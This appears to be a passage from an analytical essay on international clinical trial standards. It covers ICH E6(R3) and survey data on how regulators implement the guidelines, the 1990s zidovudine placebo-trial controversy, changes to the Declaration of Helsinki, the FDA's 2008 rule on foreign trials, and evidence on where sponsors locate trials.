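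ICH adopted E6(R3) a little more than five years after its concept paper, and even then the guideline was incomplete. WCG's *Unlocking Success ICH E6R3 BPD Playbook* (2026), from a company that sells clinical trial services, divides the guideline into general principles, an Annex 1 on trials that assign participants a treatment, and an Annex 2 on newer designs. ICH did not adopt Annex 2 until June 2026, well after the two kinds of trial it covers had become common. *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) identifies these as decentralized trials, in which participants do some or all of their visits away from the research site, and pragmatic trials, which resemble ordinary care.

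ICH's adoption of a guideline does not change any country's law. A regulator may refer directly to the ICH text or issue its own translation, and the text's legal force varies by jurisdiction. The European Union's clinical trials regulation requires sponsors to take appropriate account of the ICH guideline, which gives the text some statutory weight. The FDA issues the guideline as guidance, and a sponsor may use another method if that method meets the underlying American regulations.

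### What the 2025 version requires

E6(R3) is mostly about the sponsor. Before the trial begins, the sponsor must identify the factors that are "critical to quality", meaning that participants' safety and the reliability of the results depend on them. It then looks for risks to those factors. WCG lists the places to look, including patient selection, the consent process, randomization, data handling and the work of outside contractors. The sponsor decides how much monitoring the trial needs and describes its approach in the final report so that a regulator can judge it.

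In the trial of monthly insulin from the previous section, episodes of dangerously low blood sugar are critical both to safety and to the result, so the sponsor should check that every clinic recognizes and records them. A missing height measurement matters much less. The industry's old habit was to compare every entry in the database with the patient's chart, so a monitor might have spent as long on the missing height as on the low blood sugar.

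The investigator, usually a doctor, is responsible for the trial at one site. Besides securing ethics approval and informed consent, investigators must report serious adverse events to the sponsor immediately and see that participants get medical care for problems related to the trial. They may delegate tasks but must supervise the people who do them. They must also keep the original records and show them to monitors, auditors and government inspectors. This makes most of the other duties enforceable, because even years later an inspector can compare a patient's chart with the data in the license application.

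The ethics committee reviews the protocol, the consent materials, the recruitment plan and any payments to participants. It should have at least five members, including one whose main interest is outside medical science and one who is independent of the institution. Members with a stake in the trial should not vote on it. The committee must keep reviewing the trial at intervals that suit the risk. The district committee of three doctors in the insulin example would be too small and probably not independent enough. The sponsor would have to find another committee or help the hospital expand its own.

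### Why regulators adopt guidelines that do not bind them

ICH cannot fine a regulator or overrule it. Under its Articles of Association, regulatory members are "expected" to implement the guidelines, and the European Medicines Agency uses the same word on its page *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals*.

A regulator that wants to join ICH must already have implemented three guidelines, called Tier 1: Q1 on stability testing, Q7 on the manufacture of active ingredients, and E6. SBE News (2025), a Nigerian outlet, listed these conditions when it reported Nigeria's admission. After joining, the regulator must submit a plan to implement five more guidelines, called Tier 2, within five years. These mostly concern the reporting of side effects, but they also include the common format for license applications. Members should implement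 the remaining guidelines, Tier 3, as soon as possible. This order gives ICH the most influence over a regulator before it joins, when ICH can still withhold membership. A member that later falls behind may lose its eligibility for the Management Committee, which is a milder penalty than being refused membership.

The larger reason for regulators to comply is commercial. Since 2000, ICH has had a single format for license applications, the Common Technical Document. A company can prepare one set of studies to ICH standards, arrange it in that format and use it in many markets. A country that demands something different is more expensive to serve, so companies may apply there later or not at all, which is a serious risk for a small market.

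Suppose a drug is worth 60 in the United States, 30 in Europe and 10 in a country with lenient rules. A trial that meets Good Clinical Practice can support applications in all three, so it is worth 100 to the sponsor. A substandard trial can support only the application in the lenient country, so it is worth 10. In the earlier model, light rules saved the sponsor 12 in compliance costs, but here the sponsor would lose 90 to save that 12. The lenient country could not create such a penalty by itself and may not want one, but its local trials improve anyway if the sponsor also wants to sell in the other two markets.

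The same arrangement makes a trial easier to move. A regulator that requires data from its own patients gives companies a reason to keep some research there. ICH's E17 guideline of 2017 helps regulators accept trials that a company runs in several regions under one plan. In the model, this raises *a*, the chance of acceptance, for a foreign site. Harmonization can therefore reduce the reward for poor standards and still send more trials abroad.

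Membership also used to bring prestige with practical value, because WHO tied its label "stringent regulatory authority" to membership in ICH. Citeline's *ICH Expansion Prompts WHO To Review Definition Of 'Stringent Regulatory Authorities'* reports that WHO proposed to change the definition because ICH was growing. The European industry association agreed that a review made sense. Membership was a sign of a regulator's quality while ICH had only a few experienced members, but it became a weaker sign once ICH admitted agencies that had implemented three guidelines and were still working on the rest.

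### What the implementation surveys found

ICH pays an outside organization, the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS) in London, to check whether regulators apply the guidelines. CIRS ran a pilot with companies in 2017 and full surveys in 2019, 2021 and 2024. It asks regulators about three things. *Implementation* means the regulator has declared the process finished, usually by publishing the guideline. *Adequate implementation* means the regulator left the text unchanged or made only justified changes that did not increase the regulatory burden. *Adherence* means the regulator follows the guideline consistently in practice. CIRS then asks drug companies about their experience with the same regulators.

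All 19 regulators replied in the 2024 round of the survey, as did 26 companies, or 70% of those CIRS approached (GMP Publishing, *ICH*). The survey covered 64 guidelines (Citeline, *ICH Guidelines*). *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation* (Eglovitch, 2024) gives the clearest figures, which are for regulators outside the founding group.

| Survey | Companies | Tier 2 guidelines implemented | Tier 3 guidelines implemented |
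|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 30 | 47% | No figure |
| 2021 | 30 | 64% | 70% |
| 2024 | 26 | 73% | 79% |

CIRS attributed the rise in Tier 3 to Brazil, China and Turkey. Companies mostly agreed with what the regulators said about themselves. The entry condition also seems to work as intended. In 2024 Nigeria and South Africa were still observers but had already implemented the guidelines on stability testing and Good Clinical Practice, and they became members the next year.

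The trend somewhat overstates regulators' progress because the group changed. The 2021 survey covered six of the newer members and four observers. By 2024 there were ten newer members, including the United Kingdom, which had applied ICH guidelines for decades as part of the European Union. Adding it probably raised the average without any regulator changing its practice. Regulators also have a reason to present themselves well, since ICH uses the results to decide who can stand for the Management Committee.

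The companies' survey answers are a check on this, but they are much better at finding regulators that ask for too much than regulators that enforce too little, which are the ones forum shopping depends on. A company notices when a regulator demands an extra study because it has to pay for the study. It has much less reason to notice, or to complain, when a regulator seldom inspects trial sites. The definition of adequate implementation has the same bias, since a justified change must not add to the burden.

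The definition also distinguishes ICH guidelines from the Declaration of Helsinki, which sets only a minimum. ICH wants the same requirements everywhere, so its guidelines are meant to be a maximum as well. A representative of the Japanese industry association writes in ICH's anniversary publication that regulators should avoid adding or omitting requirements. This affects participants less than it might seem to, because Good Clinical Practice leaves matters such as compensation for injury largely to national law. A law like India's on free care for injured participants need not conflict with it. But a regulator that required more animal data before a first trial in people than the guidelines call for would be departing from them.

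*ICH survey shows strong level of guideline implementation* (Eglovitch, 2021) gives several reasons why some regulators lagged in implementing the guidelines: lack of capacity, conflicts with local requirements, additional requirements in the guidelines, and failure to understand them. Regulators were slowest to implement newer and more technical guidelines, including one on statistical principles and one on changes to a drug after approval. ICH has responded mainly with training, some of which it pays for.

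Regulators that adopt the same ICH guidelines can still apply them differently. RAPS's *ICH Survey Shows Wide Adoption of Guidelines Among Regulators, Industry* reports that in 2019, the guidelines regulators had modified more than others included Q1 and Q7, two of the three that a new member must implement before joining. The regulators all considered their changes justified, but companies are less satisfied. In a survey by ISPE, a society of pharmaceutical engineers, 48% of respondents called regulatory challenges a significant disincentive to invest in new technology, and SmartBrief's *Industry, regulators rally against barriers to innovation* singles out differing interpretations of ICH guidelines as a cause. ISPE also found that few companies were ready to use a newer guideline, Q14, partly because they doubted that regulators around the world would accept the results.

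### How much time and testing ICH has saved

ICH's supporters claim that it saves companies a lot of time and money. The basic claim is plausible, since a company can run one stability study instead of three if three regulators accept it. But the anniversary publication gives no total for these savings. One contributor to it proposed a fund for academics to study the guidelines' effects, so that more decisions would be based on evidence and fewer on expert opinion. This is a fairly serious criticism from a supporter, because it implies that the effects of ICH's 67 guidelines have not been studied enough after thirty years.

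The most concrete figures concern animal testing. Companies used to test whether a drug causes cancer by treating at least 500 ordinary mice for two years. ICH introduced an alternative that uses genetically modified mice for six months and needs fewer than half as many. ICH also shortened the longest toxicity studies in animals other than rodents from 12 months to nine, and recognized that acute toxicity tests in two species had no value to regulators. These are changes in what regulators ask for, so they don't show exactly how many animals were spared. Companies may run a test that nobody requires, but they have little reason to keep paying for a longer study once every major regulator has agreed to do without it.

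*Harmonizing health* (2025), a study by staff of CIRS and the drug company Sanofi, links ICH membership to shorter *submission lags*, the time between a drug's first approval anywhere and the company's application in a given country. The study used data from 14 multinational companies on ten markets, including China, India, Brazil and Egypt, between 2004 and 2023, and compared the lag before and after each country became involved with ICH.

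One would expect earlier applications if a common dossier makes it cheaper to apply, but they are weak evidence that ICH was the cause. A country usually joins ICH while making other reforms to its drug regulator, and faster reviews or a growing market would also attract earlier applications. The before-and-after comparison also includes observers, which may have implemented few of the guidelines. CIRS conducts ICH's surveys and Sanofi benefits from common rules, so both have an interest in the answer. A better test would compare countries that joined with similar ones that did not, and count repeated studies directly.

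### Industry's role and the founders' advantage

ICH lets companies help write the rules by which regulators will judge them. This helps because companies know which tests they are repeating and can tell regulators when a proposed rule will not work in a factory or a clinic. They are also more likely to follow a guideline that their own experts negotiated. But their interests differ from those of patients, especially over whether a costly safety test is worth keeping.

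ICH changed its procedures in response to this concern. In 2012 it gave regulators the final say on guidelines because they are responsible for public health. Since 2013 it has published more about its work, including its steering committee's agendas and reports and its active working groups' plans. Regulators also consult the public at Step 3. These changes mean that industry cannot outvote a regulator, and a determined group of regulators could adopt a guideline that companies disliked.

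They do less to limit industry's influence earlier in the process. Industry experts sit in the working groups, and at Step 2 all members, including industry, should agree on the technical document before regulators publish a draft for comment. By the time a patient or an academic sees the text, companies have usually accepted it. A regulator that wants a stronger rule has to reopen an agreement among experts who may have worked on it for years.

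Patients have no comparable position. The founding regulators thought WHO could represent patients. International patient organizations may now apply to be observers, and in 2020 ICH opened a consultation on using patients' perspectives in drug development. Fernand Sauer, a former head of the European Medicines Agency, argues in the anniversary publication that patients should participate directly, and notes that patient representatives have become full members of several of the agency's committees. Another contributor replies that the guidelines are very technical and that no group of patients could represent the world. The second point is true, but it also applies to any group of drug companies.

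The founders also have an advantage in staffing. In May 2021 ICH had 759 experts in 34 working groups. The founding members, together with Canada and Switzerland, supplied 441 of them (58%), although they made up only eight of the 18 members and ICH also had 33 observers. Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, since the FDA has far more specialists to send than the regulator of a small country. ICH has opened the working groups to regulators from outside the founding regions since 2011, and elections to the Management Committee have given some of them a part in running the organization. New members can now vote on every guideline, though experts from the richest countries will often have drafted the text.

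A country joining ICH today must first implement guidelines whose original versions date from the years when the United States, Europe and Japan ran it. Nigeria and South Africa had no vote on the main text of E6(R3), which ICH adopted ten months before they joined. They did have a vote by the time the Assembly took up Annex 2 and when ICH finished revising Q1. RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* dates the end of that revision to November 26, 2026, about 19 months after the draft.

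The founders' priorities are easiest to see in stability testing, the first problem ICH tackled. Heat and humidity shorten the life of many drugs, so storage conditions matter most in hot countries. In March 2026 the Egyptian Drug Authority told companies to follow the older Q1 series (*Adoption of The International Council for Harmonizations (ICH); Quality Guidelines*, 2026). That series left each region to define its own storage conditions for climatic zones III and IV, which cover the hot parts of the world. A company selling in those zones could still have to run different stability studies for different regions, long after ICH had ended that duplication for its founders.

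## Why the United States replaced the Declaration of Helsinki with Good Clinical Practice

The FDA helped write Good Clinical Practice, but until 2008 its regulations held foreign drug trials to the Declaration of Helsinki, which it had no part in writing. The dispute that ended this arrangement began with trials of zidovudine (AZT), an HIV drug, in pregnant women in poor countries.

An infected mother can pass HIV to her child during pregnancy, birth or breastfeeding. An American and French trial, reported in *Reduction of maternal-infant transmission of human immunodeficiency virus type 1 with zidovudine* (1994), showed that zidovudine could prevent about two thirds of these infections. By 18 months, 8.3% of the babies in the zidovudine group had HIV, compared with 25.5% in the placebo group. The regimen was demanding. Women took the drug five times a day, starting between the 14th and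 34th weeks of pregnancy, and received it intravenously during labor. Their babies then took it every six hours for six weeks.

This long course became standard care in the United States, but most infected women lived elsewhere. Thurman (1998), in *White House AIDS Czar Hails New Treatment to Reduce Mother-to-Child Transmission*, put its cost at $800 and noted that most developing countries had neither the money nor the infrastructure for it. According to an HHS briefing that Thurman passed to the president's domestic policy adviser in May 1997, $800 was 80 times the yearly health budget per person in many of the countries concerned. Women there often saw no doctor or nurse before delivery, and most breastfed.

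At a WHO meeting in Geneva in June 1994, researchers and health officials recommended the long course of zidovudine for industrialized countries and trials of simpler regimens elsewhere. They considered placebo groups the fastest way to get a valid answer. The US Department of Health and Human Services then supported nine studies in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean, several with placebo groups. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Administration of Zidovudine During Late Pregnancy and Delivery to Prevent Perinatal HIV* describes the study the agency ran with Thai partners in Bangkok. About half of the 397 women took zidovudine tablets from the 36th week of pregnancy until delivery, which cost about $50, and the rest took a placebo.

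### The dispute over the control groups

Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen, an American consumer group, objected that the trials withheld a treatment researchers already knew worked. They argued that no American committee would have allowed such a design at home, and that nothing guaranteed women in the host countries would get the drug afterward. Senator Carol Moseley-Braun took the complaint to President Clinton and cited Public Citizen's estimate that at least 1,000 children would die because of the placebo groups.

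Marcia Angell, the executive editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, supported Lurie and Wolfe in *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World* in September 1997. She relied on the Declaration's statement that every patient in a study, including the control group, should be assured of "the best proven diagnostic and therapeutic method". The sponsors had in effect replaced "best" with "local", and she feared that this would let researchers run any study in poor countries that rich ones forbade. She compared the sponsors' reasoning to the defense of the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service watched 412 poor Black men with syphilis go untreated, even after penicillin became available. That study's defenders had also said that the men would not have received treatment anyway.

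Angell's standard allowed some placebo groups in poor countries. The same issue of the journal carried a placebo-controlled trial of tuberculosis prevention in Uganda, which she thought defensible because doctors still doubted that the treatment worked in people with HIV. She rejected the argument that the placebo was justified because Ugandans did not normally receive the treatment.

HHS replied that Tuskegee was different because penicillin was widely available in the United States, while pregnant women at the trial sites had no access to zidovudine outside the research. Most women got no treatment, so a health ministry needed to know whether a $50 regimen was better than nothing. HHS also read the Declaration as requiring the best methods available in the country where the study takes place. Harold Varmus, who headed the National Institutes of Health, and David Satcher, who headed the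 CDC, argued in *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* that a placebo group gives definitive answers about safety and effectiveness in the place where people will use the drug.

The Declaration does not contain the words "available in the country", so Angell's reading fit the text better. But nobody could apply the sentence literally, because a patient who receives an experimental drug is not getting the best proven method either.

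These trials only partly fit the description of forum shopping. The sponsors went abroad because the need for a cheap regimen existed only there, not to escape American rules. Yet they could use a placebo group only because the women were too poor to get the drug. Committees at the NIH, at the CDC and in the host countries had all approved the studies, but a second committee adds little protection if it judges a trial by the local standard of care.

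### What the trials found

| Trial | Comparison | Infected babies, tested regimen | Infected babies, comparison group | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and France, long course | Placebo | 8.3% | 25.5% | 67.5% lower |
| Bangkok, short course, no breastfeeding | Placebo | 9.4% | 18.9% | 50% lower |
| Abidjan, short course, breastfeeding, at 3 months | Placebo | 15.7% | 24.9% | 37% lower |
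| Northern Thailand, shortest course, no breastfeeding | Long course | 11% | 4% | More than doubled |

The Bangkok figures are the final ones, from *Short-Course Zidovudine for Perinatal HIV-1 Transmission in Bangkok, Thailand* (1999). When the preliminary Bangkok results came out in February 1998, the CDC stopped giving placebo in its trial in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, and offered all the women there the short course, according to its *Short-Course Regimen of AZT Proven Effective in Reducing Perinatal HIV Transmission* (1998). The Abidjan result is therefore less certain. The trial's final report, *Short-course oral zidovudine for prevention of mother-to-child transmission* (1999), gives a range for the reduction in transmission from slightly below zero to 63%.

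The Bangkok trial provided the best argument for a placebo group. In the same hospitals a few years earlier, 24.2% of untreated mothers had passed HIV to their babies. In the trial's placebo group, the preliminary figure was 18.6%, and CDC did not know why it was lower. If the researchers had given everyone zidovudine and compared the result with the old rate, the drug could have seemed to prevent almost a quarter of infections even if it did nothing.

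The Bangkok trial also shows the harm of using a placebo group. At the time of the preliminary report, 35 babies in that group had HIV, compared with 17 in the zidovudine group. If the mothers in the placebo group had received the long course, and it had worked as well as it had in the United States and France, about 23 of the 35 babies would have avoided infection. But some 20,000 infected women gave birth in Thailand each year, and on the trial's figures, giving all of them the short course would prevent nearly 1,900 infections a year. Whether researchers may accept the infections in the placebo group in order to prevent many more later is an ethical question that the trial's results could not settle.

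Lallemant (2000) led a trial in northern Thailand that could show whether a design without placebos would have worked. It gave zidovudine to all 1,437 women and varied the length of treatment. Lurie and Wolfe say the NIH had pressed him to include a placebo group. According to the Guttmacher Institute's summary, shortening treatment for either the mother or the baby made it little less effective, but shortening it for both raised the infection rate from 4% to 11%. Public Citizen's *Statement Concerning an Ethical NEJM Study* (2000) presented the trial as proof that the other trials had not needed placebos.

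That claim goes somewhat too far. Lallemant's trial proved that researchers could learn something important while treating everyone, and it exposed a weakness in the shortest course that a comparison with placebo might have hidden. But it could not show how much better the shortest course was than nothing, which mattered to countries that would never be able to afford the long one. The women in the trial also fed their babies formula, so it could not show how well the drug would work where mothers breastfeed.

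### The placebo paragraph from 1989 to 2024

The WMA revised the Declaration in 2000, while this argument continued. The new paragraph 29 required researchers to test a new method against the best current one, and permitted a placebo only where no proven method existed. Paragraph 30 added that, after the study, every participant should be assured of access to the best methods it had identified. The WMA attached a note of clarification to paragraph 29 in 2002 and to paragraph 30 in 2004, and later changed the placebo rule again.

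| Version | When researchers may use a placebo although a proven treatment exists |
|---|---|
| 1989 | No explicit rule; every patient should be assured of the best proven method |
| 2000 | Never |
| Note of 2002 | For compelling scientific reasons, *or* for a minor condition with no added risk of serious or irreversible harm |
| 2008 | For compelling scientific reasons, *and* only without risk of serious or irreversible harm |
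| 2013 | The same two conditions, now also for any treatment less effective than the best proven one |
| 2024 | The same two conditions, now for any treatment "other than" the best proven one |

The change from "or" to "and" in 2008 matters most. Under the 2002 note, a sponsor with a good enough scientific reason could use a placebo even in a fatal disease. Since 2008, the risk to the patient can rule out a placebo regardless of the scientific reason. HIV infection in a baby is serious and irreversible, so the Bangkok design would fail under every version since then, unless "best proven" means the best that local patients can get, a qualification the WMA has never added. The smaller change in 2024 stops a sponsor from avoiding the conditions by claiming that its comparison treatment is different from the best one but not known to be less effective.

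Each side believed that the other's rule would hurt patients. Suppose an established antidepressant usually helps 50 patients in 100 and a placebo helps 40. A company compares its new drug with the established one, and each helps 45 in 100. Both drugs may have worked, or these patients might have improved just as much on a placebo. If a regulator approves the new drug on this evidence and it turns out to be useless, future patients will take it instead of one that works. A third group on placebo would have revealed the problem, but it would have left some patients' depression untreated for a few weeks.

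The critics could accept much of this for mild conditions and still object to it for deadly ones, where trial participants may not live to benefit from the results. Public Citizen's *Letter Urging FDA Not to Undermine the Declaration of Helsinki* reported that an FDA employee was about to defend placebos in developing countries even for life-threatening conditions for which the country had already approved effective drugs. The antidepressant argument is harder to apply to such conditions, because a trial that uses an existing treatment as the comparison is much easier to interpret when that treatment has a large and consistent effect on survival.

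### The FDA's 2008 rule

The old regulation covered foreign trials that a company had run without an investigational new drug application (IND), the filing that American trials need. The company could use the results in an American application only if it had followed the Declaration or the law of the host country, whichever gave participants more protection. The regulation reprinted the Declaration's 1989 text in full. After the WMA revised the Declaration in 2000, the FDA stated in 2001 guidance that the 1989 version still applied.

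In June 2004 the FDA proposed to drop the Declaration altogether. It received 32 comments and published the final rule on April 28, 2008, which took effect on October 27. FDA's *Human Subject Protection; Foreign Clinical Studies Not Conducted Under an Investigational New Drug Application* (2008) estimates that the rule would apply to about 575 studies a year and gives three main reasons for the change.

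One reason for the change was that standards had developed since 1989. Good Clinical Practice set out the duties of each party in a trial, including monitoring the study and reporting side effects, in more detail than the Declaration did. Another reason was data quality, since the Declaration calls badly designed research unethical but doesn't explain how to run a trial well. The last reason was control, because the WMA could change the Declaration without the FDA's agreement. Each new version would add to the confusion about which one sponsors had to follow. To keep up, the FDA would have to amend its regulation every time, and it could not lawfully do so if a revision conflicted with American law.

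The FDA thought this had already happened. Congress requires the agency to judge drugs on "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and it concluded that paragraph 29 would impose a different standard for designing trials. It considered paragraph 30 a matter of health care policy, outside its task of deciding whether products are safe and effective. The agency said this rulemaking was not the place to debate either paragraph, although its disagreement with paragraph 29 was a large part of why it could not adopt the newer text.

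Public Citizen thought that the disagreement over substance was the real reason for the change and that the other reasons were pretexts. It pointed out that 82 national medical associations supported the Declaration, while the regulators and drug industries of the United States, Europe and Japan had negotiated Good Clinical Practice among themselves. It also noted that ICH could revise its text just as the WMA could, and that the FDA could require sponsors to follow both documents, since they mostly covered different things.

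The FDA wrote its own short definition of good clinical practice into the regulation rather than citing ICH's guideline E6, partly because E6, like the Declaration, could be revised outside the FDA's control. The definition requires credible data; protection of participants' rights, safety and well-being; review by an independent ethics committee before and during the study; and informed consent. A trial that follows E6 meets the definition, and one that follows a comparable national standard may also meet it.

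The FDA's argument against requiring researchers to follow both texts was weaker. It said that citing the Declaration as well would add no protection, because Good Clinical Practice already protected participants. But the two texts plainly differed on placebos and on treatment after the trial, which is why people were arguing about them. The FDA could have said more directly that it did not want to enforce the Declaration's paragraphs on those two subjects.

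Critics also worried that, without the clause on local law, a company interested mainly in the American market might break a smaller country's law and still submit the data to the FDA. The FDA answered that the host country could refuse or stop an unlawful trial, and that sponsors who follow E6 must obey local rules anyway. But the FDA's regulation does not require sponsors to follow E6, and a company looking for lax oversight would choose a host country with weak enforcement.

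The rule also sets few requirements for the ethics committee. A committee must be "adequately constituted", but the FDA declined to specify its membership or to require training, accreditation, or approval by the host country. Sponsors used to send the FDA the members' names and qualifications. Now they send the committee's name and address with a statement that it qualifies, and keep the members' details on file in case the agency asks for them. In return, sponsors must describe how they obtained consent, what they offered participants for joining, and how they monitored the trial and trained its investigators.

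Most of this was not new to large companies. All seven that the FDA interviewed said they already followed ICH's version of Good Clinical Practice, and the agency estimated that the rule would add only $552,000 a year in paperwork costs across the whole industry. The rule probably changed very little about how large companies behaved. Its larger effect was to remove a standard they might otherwise have had to meet.

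The FDA made the same change for medical devices in a February 2018 rule, which took effect a year later. Foreign device studies that support an American application must now follow Good Clinical Practice, whereas the older device regulation cited the Declaration.

### What each standard demands

| Subject | Declaration, 2000 | Declaration, 2024 | Good Clinical Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo despite a proven treatment | Not allowed, until the 2002 note | Allowed on the two conditions above | No limit in E6 or in the FDA's definition |
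| Treatment after the trial | Access for every participant to the best methods the study identified | Arrangements before the trial for all who still need a helpful treatment, unless an ethics committee approves an exception | No duty to provide it |
| Registration | Study designs should be publicly available | Required before the first participant joins | Absent from E6 in 1996; the 2025 version treats it as part of transparency |
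| Publication | Negative and positive results should be public | The same, with inconclusive results added | No duty in 1996; the 2025 version includes public posting of results |

ICH addresses placebos in a separate guideline, E10, on the choice of control groups. Under E10, a placebo is generally inappropriate when an available treatment would prevent death or irreversible harm, which is fairly close to the Declaration's current rule for the gravest cases. However, the FDA's regulation does not mention E10, and the word "available" leaves room for the same argument about local care that divided the two sides in 1997.

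In *FDA amended rule on non-IND foreign trials criticized* (2008), Lurie and Robert Reinhard, a community adviser in San Francisco, wrote that Good Clinical Practice left out placebos, treatment after the trial and benefits for the host community. They were right about the texts, but the FDA had never enforced the Declaration's duty to provide treatment after a trial, because that duty dates from 2000 and the regulation contained the 1989 version. The amended rule removed the Declaration's older sentence about the best proven method, and the clause on local law. It also meant that the newer protections could no longer enter American regulations through the Declaration.

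On publishing trial results, the FDA pointed to a 2007 law that requires sponsors of certain trials to post them in a public database. But its regulations generally exempt a trial with no American site and no investigational new drug application, unless the drug was made in the United States and exported for the study. The law therefore does not cover many of the trials the 2008 rule addressed.

### Accepting revisions, freezing a version or leaving

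A regulator that writes an outside body's text into its rules has to decide what to do when that body revises the text. It can accept every revision, which lets people it did not appoint change its law. It can keep using one version, as the FDA did with the 1989 Declaration and the European Union did with later ones. Or it can stop using the text and write its own rule.

Freezing is the easiest choice, but it can preserve the wrong provisions. The FDA kept the 1989 sentence on the best proven method, which, read literally, is at least as strict on placebos as paragraph 29, and missed the 2000 additions unrelated to placebos. A frozen text also ages quickly. The WMA adopted its next revision in October 2008, the same month the FDA's rule took effect. If the agency had updated its regulation to the 2000 version that spring, the regulation would have been out of date within six months.

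E6 avoids the problem by directing researchers to follow ethical principles that "have their origin in the Declaration of Helsinki". Skierka and Michels note that this wording does not refer to any particular version. WMA revisions therefore cannot make it obsolete, but a sponsor and an ethics committee may disagree about which principles it covers.

The switch also moved the FDA to a standard it helps write. As a founding member of ICH, the FDA takes part in every revision of E6, but it has no vote in the WMA and could only try to persuade it. Public Citizen attributed the WMA's 2002 note on placebos largely to the FDA's objections. If Public Citizen was right, the Declaration's place in American regulations had given the WMA a reason to listen, and the FDA gave up that leverage when it dropped the Declaration. The WMA tightened the placebo rule in October 2008, but the timing alone doesn't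 show whether the American departure made this easier.

Sponsors must still meet the acceptance condition, but the FDA no longer asks whether the control group received the best proven treatment. It leaves that question to the host country and the ethics committees. Lurie expected little from the committees because, in his experience, they tend to defer to local investigators. When investigators say that a placebo is the only workable design, committee members seldom feel able to contradict them.

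## Whether common standards kept drug trials from moving to weaker review

The FDA leaves the choice of control group to the host country and its ethics committees, so the FDA's rule protects participants only as well as those committees do their work. A sponsor can still take a trial to a country that has adopted Good Clinical Practice but rarely enforces it. The best test of whether common standards made such moves less frequent would compare where sponsors ran trials before and after a country adopted the standards, using similar countries that did not adopt them as a control over the same years. Sponsors' reasons for choosing sites would help explain any change, and inspections would show whether review and trial conduct improved along with the written rules.

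Researchers have gathered some evidence of each kind, but not for the same countries and years. Trial registries record where studies take place but not the reasons for choosing those locations. Company surveys cover cost, speed and patients, but hardly cover how strict the local review is. Inspectors visit a small fraction of sites, mostly after the trial is over.

### Where companies have run trials since the 1990s

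The number of new multinational studies grew from 1990 to a peak of 1,472 in 2009 and then leveled off, according to *Clinical Research*, an analysis of about 124,000 studies on the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Some of the early growth is probably not real, since the registry opened to the public only in 2000 and many older trials may be missing from it.

*Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), from the HHS Office of Inspector General, gives the most detailed figures for a single year. It covers the drugs and biologics (which include vaccines) that the FDA approved in fiscal year 2008. Of the 121 applications with usable information on location, 80% contained data from foreign sites, and ten had no American data. Foreign sites made up 54% of all sites and enrolled 78% of the participants.

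The 78% figure overstates the usual foreign share because a single trial in Sweden enrolled almost 83,000 people. Without that trial, the share drops to about 69%. For drugs alone it was 57%. Western Europe, where regulators are well established, had 58% of the foreign participants. Central and South America had 26% of the foreign participants but only 7% of the foreign sites, so each site there enrolled far more people on average. *Global migration of clinical research during the era of trial registration* covers more trials and shows a similar pattern. Between 2006 and 2012, 83% of trial sites were in 25 rich OECD countries.

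Since then Europe's share has fallen and China's has risen steeply. The table combines figures from *Differential Globalization of Industry- and Non-Industry–Sponsored Clinical Trials*, *A decade of clinical trials in Italy (2016–2025)* and pharmaphorum's *HHS details plan to regain the US's edge in clinical trials*.

| Measure | Place | Share at start | Share at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry trials, 2006 to 2012 | Western Europe | 42.3% | 37.1% |
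| Industry trials, 2006 to 2012 | Asia | 10.8% | 15.2% |
| Commercial trials, over ten recent years | EU and its close partners in the European Economic Area | 22% | 12% |
| Commercial trials, over the same ten years | China | 5% | 18% |
| Trial starts worldwide, 2009 to 2025 | China | 1% | 32% |

A region's share of trials can fall without trials leaving it, and between 2006 and 2012 the number of trials grew in every region. China's share also depends heavily on which trials are counted. HHS credits it with 39% of all trials registered in 2024, about twice its share of commercial trials. One likely reason is that Chinese hospitals and universities run many studies themselves. Jeong, Sohn and colleagues (2017), in *Current globalization of drug interventional clinical trials*, found that industry sponsored a smaller proportion of trials in China than in the United States in 2011–2013.

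Many of the commercial trials in China may also be testing drugs that Chinese companies discovered. Trials that start in China for that reason have not moved from another country. Gardner reports that American drugmakers increasingly go to China for new medicines, and that a molecule there can reach its first trial within 18 months of discovery.

Sponsors could most plausibly seek out weaker review in Phase 1, when they can choose a single country for a trial. *Strategic inclusion of regions in multiregional clinical trials* (2019) classified more than 6,000 trials and found that 77% of Phase 1 trials were local, while 72% of Phase 3 trials covered several regions. A Phase 3 trial usually needs many countries at once, so its sponsor is likely to face at least one demanding regulator. By HHS's count, China overtook the United States in Phase 1 trials in 2021.

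### Why sponsors choose one country over another

In *Factors influencing clinical trial site selection in Europe*, Gehring, Taylor and colleagues (2013) surveyed 485 people from companies, contract research organizations (firms that run trials for others) and academic trial units. Respondents divided 100 points among four groups of factors.

| Group of factors | Early trials | Late trials |
|---|---|---|
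| Investigators, such as their record of recruiting patients | 30.2 | 29.1 |
| Hospital, such as trained staff and equipment | 28.4 | 28.3 |
| Country or region | 25.5 | 23.5 |
| Cost | 16.0 | 19.0 |

They then divided another 100 points among the factors in the country group. They gave 23.8 points to the number of eligible patients and 23.4 to the speed of approval by health ministries and ethics committees. Cost, which the survey also included in this group, received 15.2, and government financial incentives received 6.9.

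Gehring and colleagues conclude that investigators and ease of approval dominate the choice and that cost matters less. The claim about approval looks too strong. Multiplying the weights for late trials gives official approval only about 5.5 of the original 100 points. Adding the hospital's own approvals and contracts brings this to about 10, still well below the 19 points for cost. (The multiplication is rough, because respondents answered the questions separately.)

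Later studies also found that access to patients matters most in choosing trial sites. Dombernowsky, Haedersdal and colleagues (2019), in *Criteria for site selection in industry-sponsored clinical trials*, questioned 83 people who choose or recommend sites in the Nordic countries. Of these, 88% would rather reach their enrollment targets 10% sooner than cut costs at every site by 20%. Only 6% said fast contracts were what they most wanted from a site. Interviewees in *Clinical trial allocation in multinational pharmaceutical companies* also gave recruitment and data quality more weight than cost.

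None of this shows that weak review attracts sponsors, but the surveys were unlikely to detect such an effect. Respondents who cite "speed of approval" could mean that a committee is efficient or that it is careless, and few would volunteer that they prefer a careless one. The two surveys also covered European countries, whose rules are fairly similar.

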